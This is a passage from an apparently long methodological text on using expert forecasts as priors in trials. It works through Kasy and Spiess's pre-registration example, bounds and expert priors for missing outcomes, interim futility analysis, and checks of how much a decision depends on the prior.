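The model also has no reviewers who could ask for missing results, and the analyst and decision-maker interact only once. A contractor who hoped to work for the ministry again might report a bad result to protect its reputation, and assuming the worst about every missing result would then be too harsh. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) includes research and reputational costs in its model of how journals should choose what to publish.

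Finally, the theory covers a single decision about a joint null hypothesis. If the ministry rejects the hypothesis that training has no effect in either city, it cannot tell from the test which city to expand the scheme in. Kasy and Spiess leave the choice among several hypotheses to future work.

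## A test built from 208 expert forecasts

Kasy and Spiess apply their theory to the button-pressing experiment. They imagine an analyst who will run only two of its arms and must choose a test before seeing any results, using the 208 academics' forecasts as the prior. Readers can rebuild most of the calculation from the results in DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort?*. Doing so reveals a misprinted formula and several power figures that look too low.

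### The null hypothesis and the prior

The first arm paid 4 cents per 100 points, and the second gave a 1% chance of $1 per 100 points. Kasy and Spiess compare both with the arm that paid 1 cent per 100 points, rather than with the unpaid arm. The first effect is therefore that of paying 3 cents more, and the second is that of replacing a sure payment with a lottery worth the same on average. The null hypothesis is that both effects are zero.

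People in the 1-cent arm scored 2,029 points on average. Subtracting this known result from each forecast score gives a forecast of the effect.

| | 4 cents | 1% chance of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast score | 2,057 | 1,967 |
| Forecast effect (prior mean) | 28 | −62 |
| SD of forecasts across experts (prior SD) | 121 | 253 |
| Actual effect | 103 | −133 |

DellaVigna and Pope promised five randomly chosen respondents $1,000 each, minus the respondent's mean squared error divided by 200. Because the penalty was based on squared error, experts had an incentive to report the mean of their beliefs, which makes the average forecast a sensible prior mean.

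Both prior means are small compared with the prior standard deviations, so the prior gives little information about the direction of the effects. It does allow for large effects, especially from the lottery.

Kasy and Spiess assume that the prior for the two effects is jointly normal, with the same covariance matrix as the forecasts:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}14{,}610&c\\c&64{,}227\end{pmatrix}.$$

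The diagonal entries are the squares of 121 and 253, before rounding. The covariance $c$ measures whether experts who gave high forecasts for one arm also gave high forecasts for the other. Calculating it requires the individual forecasts, but the published table gives only the mean and standard deviation for each arm. The calculations below set $c$ to zero unless otherwise noted. A correlation of 0.5 would make $c$ about 15,300.

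### Two estimates with one control group

The imaginary trial has 100 people per arm, compared with about 550 in the real one. Its standard errors depend on how much individual scores vary. The published standard error for the 1-cent arm is 27.47 points with 558 people, so the standard deviation of individual scores is $27.47\times\sqrt{558}=649$ points. The same calculation gives 626 for the 4-cent arm and 670 for the lottery.

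Write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the estimated effects of 4 cents and the lottery. Each is the average score in its own arm minus the average score in the control arm. If the people in the control arm happen to be 50 points slower than usual, both estimates are 50 points too high. The shared control group therefore gives the estimates a positive covariance equal to the variance of the control average. The variance of each estimate is the variance of the control average plus the variance of the average in the estimate's own arm. With 100 people per arm, the covariance matrix of the estimates around the true effects is

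$$S_0=\begin{pmatrix}8{,}134&4{,}211\\4{,}211&8{,}700\end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard errors are 90 and 93 points, and the correlation between the estimates is 0.5. The correlation would be lower if the control arm were larger than the other two.

Before the trial, the analyst is uncertain about both the true effects and the chance errors. The matrix for the results the analyst expects to see is the sum of the two:

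$$S=\Sigma+S_0=\begin{pmatrix}22{,}743&4{,}211+c\\4{,}211+c&72{,}927\end{pmatrix}.$$

### The likelihood ratio

If the analyst knows that both arms will report, the best plan is a likelihood-ratio test. Under the null, the vector of estimates $X$ is normal with mean zero and covariance $S_0$. Under the prior, it is normal with mean $\mu=(28,-62)$ and covariance $S$. With $|S|$ for the determinant of $S$, the logarithms of the two densities are

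$$\begin{aligned}
\text{null:}&\quad -\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log|S_0|-\tfrac12X'S_0^{-1}X\\
\text{prior:}&\quad -\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log|S|-\tfrac12(X-\mu)'S^{-1}(X-\mu).
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the log likelihood ratio:

$$\tfrac12X'S_0^{-1}X-\tfrac12(X-\mu)'S^{-1}(X-\mu)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|S_0|}{|S|}.$$

The first term is large when the estimates are far from zero, and the second term subtracts little when the estimates are close to the forecasts. The last term does not depend on the data.

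Kasy and Spiess print this formula with the signs of the first two terms reversed and without the halves. The missing halves are harmless, because the critical value can be adjusted to account for them. The reversed signs would produce a test that rejects the null when the estimates are close to zero. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since such a test would have an expected power below 5%, and they report 52%.

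Suppose the small trial found the same effects as the real experiment, a gain of 103 points from 4 cents and a loss of 133 from the lottery. The three terms are 3.31, −0.17 and −1.72, which add up to 1.42. These results are about 4.2 times as likely under the prior as under the null. A 5% test rejects the null when this ratio is above about 1.8, so it rejects here.

The two estimates are 1.1 and 1.4 standard errors from zero, so neither is significant alone. They are convincing together because they have opposite signs. An unusual control group would push both estimates in the same direction, so it cannot easily explain why one scheme did better than the control and the other did worse.

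### How much the forecasts add

The Wald statistic, $X'S_0^{-1}X$, is twice the first term. It measures how far the estimates are from zero, allowing for their standard errors and correlation. A standard Wald test does not use the forecasts. It rejects when the statistic exceeds 5.99, which Kasy and Spiess round to 6. In the example above, the statistic is 6.6. If the lottery had raised the score by 133 points instead of lowering it, the statistic would have been 2.3.

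Kasy and Spiess report an expected power of 0.52 for the optimal test and 0.50 for the Wald test. The forecasts of 208 experts therefore add only 2 percentage points. Completing the square shows why. The optimal test rejects when

$$(X+\delta)'(S_0^{-1}-S^{-1})(X+\delta),\qquad \delta=S_0\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

is large. The shift $\delta$ is the two-arm version of the shift in Hoff's test for a single estimate. For the ministry's training scheme, it was almost a full standard error. Here it is about 12 points for the 4-cent arm and almost zero for the lottery, so the optimal test treats gains and losses nearly alike, as the Wald test does.

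The forecasts change the shape of the rejection region. If the 4-cent estimate is zero, the Wald test rejects when the lottery estimate is more than 198 points from zero in either direction. The optimal test rejects for a gain above about 190 points or a loss above about 177. The optimal test is slightly more sensitive to the lottery because the experts thought a large effect was more likely there. An analyst could reasonably give up this small advantage to use the Wald test, which can be described in one sentence of a pre-analysis plan.

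### The price of a missing arm

If an arm is missing, the decision-maker applies the worst-case rule. Write $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the two estimates divided by their standard errors, and $r$ for the correlation between them. The Wald statistic is then

$$X'S_0^{-1}X=t_2^2+\frac{(t_1-rt_2)^2}{1-r^2}.$$

If the 4-cent arm is missing, the decision-maker chooses $t_1$ to make this as small as possible. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when $t_1=rt_2$. The least favourable value is therefore about half of the lottery's $t_2$ rather than zero, as we would expect if an unusual control group had produced the lottery estimate.

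This leaves $t_2^2$, which must still exceed 5.99. The lottery estimate therefore has to be more than 2.45 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, the same increase as for independent estimates. In points, the threshold rises from 183 to 228. When only the lottery arm has results, the test rejects a true null just 1.4% of the time. Based on the published table, expected power in that case is 41%, compared with 51% if the analyst had registered a test of the lottery arm only.

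Losing either arm would have reversed the decision in the example, because neither estimate is close to 2.45 standard errors. With a prior that linked the two arms, the remaining estimate could have informed beliefs about the missing arm, but the worst-case rule does not allow this.

### Which arms to register

Kasy and Spiess next suppose that the 4-cent arm will be available with probability 0.5 and the lottery arm with probability 0.7, independently. Both arms are available 35% of the time, only the lottery arm 35%, only the 4-cent arm 15%, and neither 15%. The linear programme produces a plan with an expected power of 0.32, but the plan's rejection region is complicated.

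They also look for the best simple plan. A simple plan names a set of arms and rejects only if results arrive for all of them and their Wald statistic exceeds the usual 5% threshold. Naming both arms gives an expected power of about 0.18 (0.35 × 0.50), while naming only the lottery gives 0.26. The best simple plan therefore leaves out the 4-cent arm, even though its results will be available half the time.

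Naming the 4-cent arm as well would make a rejection impossible whenever that arm was missing, which is half the time. When its results were available, they would add too little to make up for this. The experts agreed that raising the payment from 1 cent to 4 cents would have a small effect, which a trial with 100 people per arm will usually miss. They disagreed about the lottery, so its prior is wide, which makes a large and easily detected effect more likely. Based on the published table, a test of the 4-cent arm alone has an expected power of 25% when the arm is available, half that of the lottery.

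Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that results from the 4-cent and lottery arms are available. Naming both arms has an expected power of $0.50\,p_1p_2$. The lottery test's power of 0.26 corresponds to 0.37 when that arm's results are available, so naming only the lottery has an expected power of $0.37\,p_2$. Naming both arms therefore has higher expected power only if $p_1$ is above about three-quarters. $p_2$ cancels out of this comparison because both plans need the lottery results.

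Kasy and Spiess map the best choice for every pair of probabilities that the two arms' results will be available. With the table's figures, naming only the 4-cent arm is better than naming only the lottery when the 4-cent arm's result is more than about twice as likely to be available as the lottery's.

### Separate thresholds

A plan can be simple and still use whichever arms have results. In an appendix, Kasy and Spiess let the analyst register a separate threshold for each set of arms that might have results. Their best plan of this kind rejects if the 4-cent estimate is more than 3.64 standard errors from zero, if the lottery estimate is more than 2.92 standard errors from zero, or if the Wald statistic for both exceeds 2.85² (8.12). They report an expected power of 0.31, close to the linear programme's 0.32.

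These thresholds are stricter than a 5% test requires. The Wald statistic is never smaller than the square of either estimate, measured in standard errors. A lottery estimate beyond 2.92 standard errors therefore means a Wald statistic above 8.5, which exceeds 8.12. An estimate beyond the 4-cent threshold also means a Wald statistic above 8.12. When both arms report, the test thus rejects exactly when the Wald statistic exceeds 8.12. For two estimates, the probability of this under the null is $e^{-8.12/2}$, or 1.7%.

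The analyst could lower both single-arm thresholds to 2.85 without increasing the size. Lowering all three to 2.45 brings the size to exactly 5%. The resulting test is the ordinary Wald test combined with the worst-case rule, so the analyst could register it without any special calculation.

The next table compares the published power figures with values recalculated from DellaVigna and Pope's table, for 100 people per arm and uncorrelated forecasts.

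| Plan | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| *Both arms certain to report* | | |
| Optimal test | 52% | 63% |
| Wald test | 50% | 62% |
| *Availability of 0.5 and 0.7* | | |
| Optimal plan | 32% | at least 38% |
| Separate thresholds as printed | 31% | 31% |
| Threshold of 2.45 throughout | not given | 38% |
| Lottery arm only | 26% | 36% |
| Both arms required | 18% | 22% |

The figure for the lottery arm alone is the easiest to check because it does not depend on the covariance of the forecasts. It is 36%, higher than the published figure for the best possible plan. For the other plans, a correlation of 0.5 between the forecasts makes little difference. It lowers the Wald test's power from 62% to 59% when both arms report.

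The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Halving the sample to 50 people per arm would reproduce the published 26% for the lottery but would give 46% rather than 50% for the Wald test. The software has to divide the possible estimates into a grid, which may introduce some error. The examples in the tutorial for *The PAP App* use different inputs, so they do not settle the question.

In the recalculated figures, the printed thresholds do worse than ignoring the 4-cent arm, and the corrected thresholds do only 2 points better. In both sets of figures, requiring both arms works poorly when one of them is often missing.

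### Disagreement and sample size

Kasy and Spiess describe the example as a calibration to illustrate their theory, and give two reasons for caution. One is that they use the variance across experts as the prior variance, although it doesn't measure any individual expert's uncertainty. This choice is the main reason the lottery arm looks so promising. Across all 15 arms, the average forecast was typically wrong by 112 points. If the analyst used 112 points as the prior standard deviation for both arms, a single-arm test would have expected power of 25% for the lottery and 23% for 4 cents. The lottery would still be the better arm to register, but mainly because its results are more likely to be available.

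A better prior could therefore change which arm the analyst registers and how much power the plan seems to have, but it could not change the size of the test.

The other reason is the reduced sample size. With the original sample, a test of the lottery arm alone would have an expected power of 77%, and a test of the 4-cent arm alone 57%. The Wald statistic for the actual results is about 37, so the test easily rejects the joint null regardless of what the experts expected. If either arm had gone missing, the other's estimate would still have passed the worst-case threshold of 2.45 standard errors. The lottery estimate is 3.4 standard errors below zero, and the 4-cent estimate is 2.7 from zero.

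## Missing participants and unfinished trials

In the button-pressing experiment, losing one arm would have left the other arm's estimate intact. But when a trial loses participants, the published estimate may be wrong, and forecasts of the treatment effect don't show by how much. Experts can help by judging how the people who left differ from those who stayed, which the trial's data cannot show.

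Suppose the labour ministry runs another trial of its training scheme. A year later, the evaluators have lost touch with 20% of the training group and 10% of the control group. Among those who answered the survey, 40% of the training group and 34% of the control group have jobs. The 6-point difference is twice what the scheme needs to break even, but it covers only the people who answered.

### Missing at random or not

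Outcomes are missing at random if, among people who are alike in everything the evaluators recorded, those with good and bad outcomes are equally likely to drop out. For example, young people might be more likely to move away and less likely to have a job. If movers and stayers of the same age are equally likely to have a job, the evaluators can correct for the missing outcomes by adjusting for age.

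Outcomes are missing not at random if dropping out depends on the outcome even among people who look alike in the data. In an employment trial, people who found work may be too busy to answer the survey, or people who didn't may be reluctant to say so. These explanations require opposite corrections, and the evaluators can't tell from their data which is right.

Many analysts leave out participants whose outcomes are missing. White (2004), in *Eliciting and using expert opinions about informatively missing outcome data*, reports a survey of 71 trials in four medical journals, of which 63 had missing outcomes. In 26 of those 63, the researchers measured the outcome only once, and in 24 of the 26 they excluded everyone without a measurement. If a trial of 80 participants excludes 20 for this reason, its estimate is as convincing as the same estimate from a complete trial of 60 only if the outcomes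 are missing at random.

### Bounds with no assumptions

Without assuming anything about the lost participants, an analyst can bound the effect using the lowest and highest possible employment rates in each group. If none of the lost trainees has a job, the training group's rate is 0.8 × 40 = 32%, and if all of them do, it is 52%. The limits for the control group are 0.9 × 34 = 30.6% and 40.6%. The effect therefore lies between 32 − 40.6 = −8.6 points and 52 − 30.6 = 21.4 points.

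These bounds are 30 points wide, the sum of the shares lost from the two groups. Losing a smaller share of participants would narrow them, whereas recruiting more people would not. If the evaluators had lost only 2% of the training group and 1% of the control group, the bounds would run from 4.5 to 7.5 points, entirely above break-even.

The economist Charles Manski applied such bounds to causal questions in 1990. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had tried the idea on surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the results were so conservative. In a trial of haloperidol for schizophrenia that White describes, a third of the patients on the drug and half of those on placebo had no recorded outcome. Bounds calculated from the patient numbers run from −37 to 45 points.

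Outcomes without a natural maximum are even harder to bound. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) examines the value of households' production animals in the evaluation of Progresa, a Mexican cash-transfer programme. It uses the largest value among respondents, $59,304, as the maximum. Losing 10% of each group would then give bounds almost $12,000 apart. Another method, Lee bounds, puts the effect between $318 and $714, but only for people who would respond whichever group they were in.

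Using Lee bounds for the training scheme means assuming that an offer of training can make people stop answering the survey but never makes them start. Controls answered more often, so the analyst removes the surplus, which is one-ninth of the controls who answered. The estimated effect is 1.75 points if only people without jobs are removed and 14.25 points if only people with jobs are removed. Both estimates are above zero, but the range between them includes the break-even effect.

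These all bound the effect of offering the training. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) points out that when some people ignore their assignment, filling in missing outcomes with the extreme possible values does not bound the effect of attending it.

### A prior for the people who left

Write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the observed employment rates in the training and control groups, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$ for the shares lost, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ for the lost people's employment rate minus the observed rate. The overall rate in the training group is $(1-\alpha_1)p_1+\alpha_1(p_1+\delta_1)=p_1+\alpha_1\delta_1$, and likewise for the control group. The treatment effect is therefore

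$$\tau=(p_1-p_0)+\alpha_1\delta_1-\alpha_0\delta_0.$$

The trial data provide everything except $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$, which have to come from experts. Statisticians call this approach a pattern-mixture model because it mixes the averages for people with and without a recorded outcome. They could instead ask experts how much having a job changes the odds of dropping out, but most people find that question harder.

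Suppose the experts think that, in both groups, the employment rate is 10 points lower among people lost to follow-up than among those who were followed, with a standard deviation of 5. This lowers the training group's estimated rate by 2 points and the control group's by 1, so the estimated effect falls from 6 points to 5.

The experts' uncertainty also adds to the variance of the estimate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their judgements about the two groups, the added variance is

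$$\left(0.2^2+0.1^2-2\rho\times0.2\times0.1\right)\times5^2=1.25-\rho.$$

This is 1.25 squared points if the judgements are independent and 0.25 if they are perfectly correlated. The second figure is smaller because an error common to both groups partly cancels out. The facilitator therefore also has to ask about the correlation, with a conditional question like the one about the ministry's two training arms.

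With 550 people per group at the start, the observed difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the experts' uncertainty raises it to at most 3.4. With 5,500 people per group, the standard error is 1.0, and that uncertainty raises it to 1.1 or 1.5, depending on the correlation. Uncertainty about the missing people does not shrink as the trial grows, so it matters most in large trials.

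Missing participants bias the estimated effect more if they differ from those followed up in opposite directions in the two groups than if they differ in the same direction. If missing participants in both groups were less likely to work, the gap would have to reach 30 percentage points before the effect fell to break-even. The effect would also fall to break-even if missing trainees were 10 points less likely to work and missing controls were 10 points more likely.

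The ministry can then combine the corrected estimate with its panel's forecast of the treatment effect (mean 5, standard deviation 4). Treating the judgements about the two groups as independent gives a 78% chance of breaking even, compared with 85% if the analyst ignores the missing participants. However, experts who believe in the scheme may also assume that the missing trainees are doing well, and the calculation would then count their optimism twice.

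### Two elicitations from real trials

*Eliciting and using expert opinions about dropout bias in randomized controlled trials* (White, Carpenter and colleagues, 2007) applied this method to a trial of training for *British Medical Journal* peer reviewers. The organisers offered reviewers face-to-face training, postal training or none, then scored the quality of a later review. They had no score for 28% of the postal group, compared with 6% of the control group. White had given the detailed figures in his earlier talk.

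Twenty-two of the journal's staff, who had not seen the results, estimated how much better or worse reviewers without a score would have done than the others. Their pooled estimate was 0.21 points worse, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The table shows how this affected the estimated effect of postal training.

| Assumption about missing scores | Effect | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
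| Missing at random | 0.291 | 0.077 | 0.140 to 0.442 |
| Experts, correlation of 1 | 0.246 | 0.126 | −0.001 to 0.493 |
| Experts, correlation of 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.140 | −0.028 to 0.520 |
| Experts, correlation of 0 | 0.246 | 0.153 | −0.053 to 0.545 |

The experts' answers lowered the estimate by only about a sixth, but they made the interval 1.6 to 2 times as wide. White and colleagues had not asked the staff for the correlation, so they could only try several values. With a correlation of zero, precision fell as much as if three-quarters of the participants had been discarded.

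White did ask for it in a trial of counselling to help people with schizophrenia keep taking their medication. The four centres answered 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1, and he could not tell whether they really disagreed or had found the question too hard. Staff at one centre asked, "Why don't we just collect them?" They then wrote a short questionnaire so that carers could report on patients who had not responded.

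*Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* (Mason, Gomes and colleagues, 2017) uses IMPROVE, a trial of 613 patients with a ruptured aortic aneurysm, a burst in the body's main artery. Surgeons treated one group with open surgery and the other, where possible, with endovascular repair, which repairs the artery from inside. Three months later, 21% of the survivors had not completed a quality-of-life questionnaire, on which perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0.

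The researchers invited 46 doctors, nurses and coordinators on the trial to take a web survey, and 26 completed it. The survey gave the score of Alfred, a typical open-surgery patient who had returned his questionnaire. It then asked for the likely scores of two similar patients who had not: Bill, from the open-surgery group, and Chris, from the endovascular group.

On a 100-point version of the scale, the experts on average expected open-surgery patients who had not responded to score 4 points lower than those who had. Doctors expected them to score 9 points lower, but nurses expected them to score 6 points higher. Among non-responders, the experts expected endovascular patients to score 11 points higher than open-surgery patients. Thirteen of the 25 experts whose answers the researchers summarised thought the scores in the two groups were positively correlated, and 11 saw no correlation.

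If the scores were missing at random, the endovascular strategy improved quality of life by 0.062 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.130). With the experts' pooled prior, the gain was 0.076 and the interval was almost twice as wide (−0.054 to 0.198). The smallest gain that matters to patients is 0.03. If both posteriors are roughly normal, the pooled prior lowered the chance of a gain at least that large from about 82% to 76%, even though it raised the estimate. That chance was 38% with the most sceptical expert's prior and 100% with the most enthusiastic expert's.

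Mason and colleagues conclude that the endovascular strategy still improves quality of life. That is the most likely reading, but there are reasons to doubt the experts' answers. All 26 worked on the trial and had some familiarity with its published results, and 21 correctly named the group that had done better. The researchers also admit that their wording did not clearly distinguish uncertainty about an average from variation among patients. An expert asked for the plausible range of Bill's score may have described how much patients vary, which would make the final interval too wide.

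*A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* recommends asking experts at the design stage, before they can know the results. They may still judge poorly. One way to check is to compare experts' opinions about the bias in a trial with evidence from published meta-analyses, as Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to do in *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*.

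### Bounds compared with expert priors

Asking experts only for limits is a middle option between bounds with no assumptions and a full prior. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) proposes limiting the share of missing participants who differ from those observed, or how far their outcomes can differ. The table shows results for the training scheme under several assumptions, ignoring sampling error.

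| Assumption about the lost people | Effect on employment (points) |
|---|---|
| Missing at random | 6 |
| None | −8.6 to 21.4 |
| At most half in each group differ from those observed | −1.3 to 13.7 |
| Employment rate up to 20 points lower, never higher | 2 to 8 |
| 10 points lower (SD 5), independent between groups | 5, with a 95% range of 2.8 to 7.2 |
| 10 points lower (SD 5), perfectly correlated | 5, with a 95% range of 4 to 6 |

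Bounds settle the decision only when the break-even effect lies outside them, and here it lies inside all three sets. The bounds also don't show which values are more likely, so a ministry that adopts schemes based on expected payoff cannot decide from them alone. A prior lets it calculate an expected effect, here 5 points, which is above the break-even of 3 and so favours adoption, but this result is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. The decision remains unsettled if experts whom the ministry trusts equally would lead it to different choices, as the two most extreme experts in IMPROVE might have done.

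It makes sense to calculate the no-assumption bounds first because doing so takes almost no effort. If both bounds are above break-even, or both are below it, by more than sampling error could explain, the ministry does not need to consult anyone about the missing people.

Some analysts rely on a statistical model instead of either method. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, Ohnishi and Sabbaghi (2022) re-analysed an evaluation of India's national health insurance programme, allowing for outcomes missing not at random. They found significant effects that earlier analyses had not. Decision-makers using such a result need to judge the model's assumptions about how people respond to the programme and how outcomes vary.

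### When a trial stops halfway

A trial that ends early also has fewer participants than planned, but if the cause is a funding cut, it usually has nothing to do with participants' outcomes. The analyst can then combine the prior with the interim estimate as usual, using a larger standard error. Suppose the ministry's original trial, which would have had a standard error of 3 points, stops with half its planned data. The standard error rises to 3√2, or 4.2 points. If the interim estimate is zero, combining it with the panel's prior gives a posterior mean of 2.6 points, just below break-even.

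Often the organisers can still choose whether to continue. They can calculate the predictive probability, which is the chance that the final result will pass a threshold, given the prior and the interim data. Write $t$ for the fraction of the planned data already collected, $y_1$ for the interim estimate, $y_2$ for the estimate from participants still to come and $\sigma$ for the planned final standard error. The final estimate will be

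$$y=t\,y_1+(1-t)\,y_2.$$

Combining the prior with $y_1$ gives a posterior with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The future estimate $y_2$ is therefore centred on $m$. Its variance is $v+\sigma^2/(1-t)$, which adds the uncertainty about the effect to the chance variation among the remaining participants. Since $y_1$ is already known, the probability that $y$ will exceed a threshold $k$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,y_1+(1-t)\,m-k}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2v+(1-t)\sigma^2}}\right).$$

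*Conditional power, predictive power and probability of success in clinical trials* (Kundu, Samanta and Mondal, 2021) derives versions of this formula for several kinds of outcome. For the ministry, $t$ is 0.5 and the threshold for a significant gain is 4.9 points. With an interim estimate of zero and the panel's prior, the final estimate has an expected value of 1.3 points and a standard deviation of 2.6, so it has an 8% chance of exceeding that threshold.

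Suppose the ministry stops the trial if this probability is below 10%. The table compares the panel's prior with a flat prior and an enthusiast's prior, which has a mean gain of 8 points and a standard deviation of 2.

| Prior | Chance of passing if the interim estimate is 0 | Trial stops if the interim estimate is below | Chance that a trial of a useless scheme continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5% | 1.1 points | 40% |
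| Panel | 8% | 0.4 points | 46% |
| Enthusiast | 24% | −2.2 points | 70% |

With the enthusiast's prior, the trial would continue even if the trainees were 2 points less likely to have jobs than the controls. Continuing would waste money and participants' time, but it would not make a false rejection more likely than in a trial with no interim check, because the final test does not use the prior.

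Kundu and colleagues imagine an interim analysis of a real trial of antibiotics for appendicitis. An optimistic prior raises the predictive probability from 87% to 94%. The distortion can be much larger in a replication, a study that repeats an earlier one. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) warns that a prior based on a significant original result can make success look very likely even when the interim data suggest otherwise.

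### When continuing is right

Relying too heavily on interim data can end a useful trial. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes LUME-Lung 2, a trial of a lung cancer drug. Halfway through, its monitoring board calculated a 10% chance of a significant result if the trend so far continued. This was below the 20% limit, so the board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. The later analysis found a significant benefit (p = 0.0435).

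If the board had assumed the effect the trial's planners expected, the chance would have been 62%. With a flat prior, the predictive probability from the same interim result is about 19%, so even a mildly favourable prior would have kept the trial going. The board's assessment of whether the cancer had progressed also differed from the one used in the final analysis, which may explain part of the reversal.

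A prior is most useful when experts know why early results might mislead. Some cancer drugs take months to work, so a good drug can look useless at first. In *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025) simulated a trial of 1,200 patients with a prior from a hypothetical expert who thought a delay likely. They stopped the trial halfway if the predictive probability of success was below 10%. This rule stopped 69% of the trials in which the drug did nothing, but only 5.5% of those in which it worked after a three-month delay. A conventional rule that stopped about as many trials of the ineffective drug also stopped 15% of those in which the drug worked after the delay.

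The prior matters more at an early check, when the organisers would mostly be acting on what the expert believed before the trial began. In simulations by Salsbury and colleagues, the predictive probability was below 10% or above 90% in only 29% of trials after a fifth of the planned deaths, and in 60% by the halfway point. As a useful safeguard, the protocol for *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns* requires the researchers to calculate the predictive probability at the halfway point under a neutral, a sceptical and an enthusiastic prior.

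## How much the decision depends on the prior

The labour ministry can check its final decision under several priors, as the newborn trial's researchers must do at the halfway point. With the panel's prior, the ministry's original trial gave a posterior mean of 3.08 points, only 0.08 above break-even, so a slightly different prior could lead the ministry to drop the scheme.

### A procedure for checking the decision

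1. Write down the decision rule and its threshold.
2. Recalculate the posterior under other priors that well-informed people could reasonably have held before the trial.
3. Find the prior at which the decision changes, and ask whether a reasonable person could hold it.
4. Compare the trial's estimate with what the prior predicted.
5. If reasonable priors lead to different decisions, tell the decision-maker, and weigh the cost of more data against the cost of a mistake.

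Suppose the ministry adopts the scheme if the posterior mean is above 3 points. The table shows the second step for the trial's estimate of 2 points, which has a standard error of 3.

| Prior | Mean | SD | Posterior mean | Chance of breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 5 | 4 | 3.08 | 51% |
| Panel's forecast halved | 2.5 | 4 | 2.18 | 37% |
| Sceptical | 0 | 4 | 1.28 | 24% |
| Narrower sceptical | 0 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 18% |
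| Enthusiastic | 5 | 3.04 | 3.48 | 59% |
| Flat | none | none | 2.00 | 37% |

The ministry would adopt the scheme under only two of the six priors. Halving the forecast is a severe correction but not an absurd one, since experts often overestimate the effects of social programmes.

A minister who wants a 70% chance of breaking even has an easier decision, because none of these priors gives a probability near that. With a standard deviation of 4, the panel would have had to forecast a gain of 8.3 points to reach 70%. Whether the evidence is enough to decide therefore depends on the rule the minister uses.

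More data would also make the decision depend less on the prior. With four times as many participants, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the weight on the prior would fall from 0.36 to 0.12. If the estimate were still 2 points, prior means of 0 and 5 would give posterior means of 1.75 and 2.37, so the sceptic and the panel would both reject the scheme. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) proves a general result of this kind, that decisions based on any two priors that meet mild conditions become equivalent as the sample grows.

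That convergence doesn't happen for questions that can't be answered from the trial data, such as how the people who dropped out are doing. Falconer and colleagues give the extreme example of a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. The company will have no data until a breach occurs, and it would then probably change the system, which would make the old prior obsolete.

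### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed formal sceptical and enthusiastic priors so that analysts would not have to find a sceptic and an enthusiast for each trial. In a common version, the sceptical prior has a mean of zero and assigns a 5% chance to an effect larger than the one the planners hope for. The enthusiastic prior has the hoped-for effect as its mean and assigns a 5% chance to an effect below zero. If the ministry hopes for 5 points, both priors have a standard deviation of 5/1.645, or 3.04. These are the last two normal priors in the table.

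A conclusion is most convincing when it holds even under a prior that opposes it. In the British neutron trial, the data supported stopping even when combined with the clinicians' prior, which was fairly favourable to neutron therapy. After the ministry's trial, however, the sceptic would still reject the scheme and the enthusiast would still adopt it.

Analysts use "sceptical" for different kinds of prior. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, distinguishes a prior centred on harm from one centred on zero, which represents a world where most effects are small. He recommends the zero-centred prior as the default for clinical trials. For the ministry, even this prior is centred 3 points below break-even. A prior centred on break-even would be neutral about the decision and give a posterior mean of 2.36.

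The FDA suggests using a sceptical prior for a drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed in trials, or when the drug is unlikely to improve much on existing treatments. It adds that such priors have not been standard practice in drug development. The ministry could apply the same reasoning if most earlier training schemes had disappointing results.

### Finding the prior that changes the decision

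Instead of trying one prior after another, an analyst can start from the decision and work backwards. With a threshold of $k$, the posterior mean exceeds $k$ when

$$\frac{\mu-k}{\gamma^2}>\frac{k-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is the prior's margin above the threshold multiplied by its precision, and the right side is the estimate's shortfall multiplied by its precision. For the ministry, $k$ is 3, $y$ is 2 and $\sigma^2$ is 9, so the condition becomes

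$$\mu>3+\frac{\gamma^2}{9}.$$

Adoption requires a prior mean above 4 points if the prior standard deviation is 3, above 4.78 if it is 4, and above 7 if it is 6. No normal prior with a mean at or below the break-even level of 3 points can justify adoption, whatever its spread, because the estimate is also below 3.

The panel's forecast of 5 points exceeds the requirement by only 0.22 points. Changing the range of an on-screen slider can shift forecasts by far more than that, so an analyst should not describe the decision as settled.

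In a reverse-Bayes analysis, the analyst chooses the level of credibility the posterior must reach, then works out from the data which prior would produce it. Readers can then judge whether that prior is plausible, without first having to agree on one. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) review this approach, which dates back more than 70 years, in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*.

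The method can also test a significant result. Suppose the trial had found a gain of 7 points, 2.33 standard errors from zero. For a prior centred on zero, the posterior's 95% interval just touches zero when

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\sigma^2}=\left(\frac{1.96}{2.33}\right)^2\approx 0.71.$$

This gives a prior standard deviation of 4.6 points. Someone who was 95% sure that the effect lay between −9 and 9 points would have roughly this prior. That is a reasonable view of a training scheme, so a reasonable sceptic could still doubt that the scheme works at all. But the sceptic's posterior mean would be 4.9 points, which is enough for adoption under the payoff rule.

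### Acting on a set of priors

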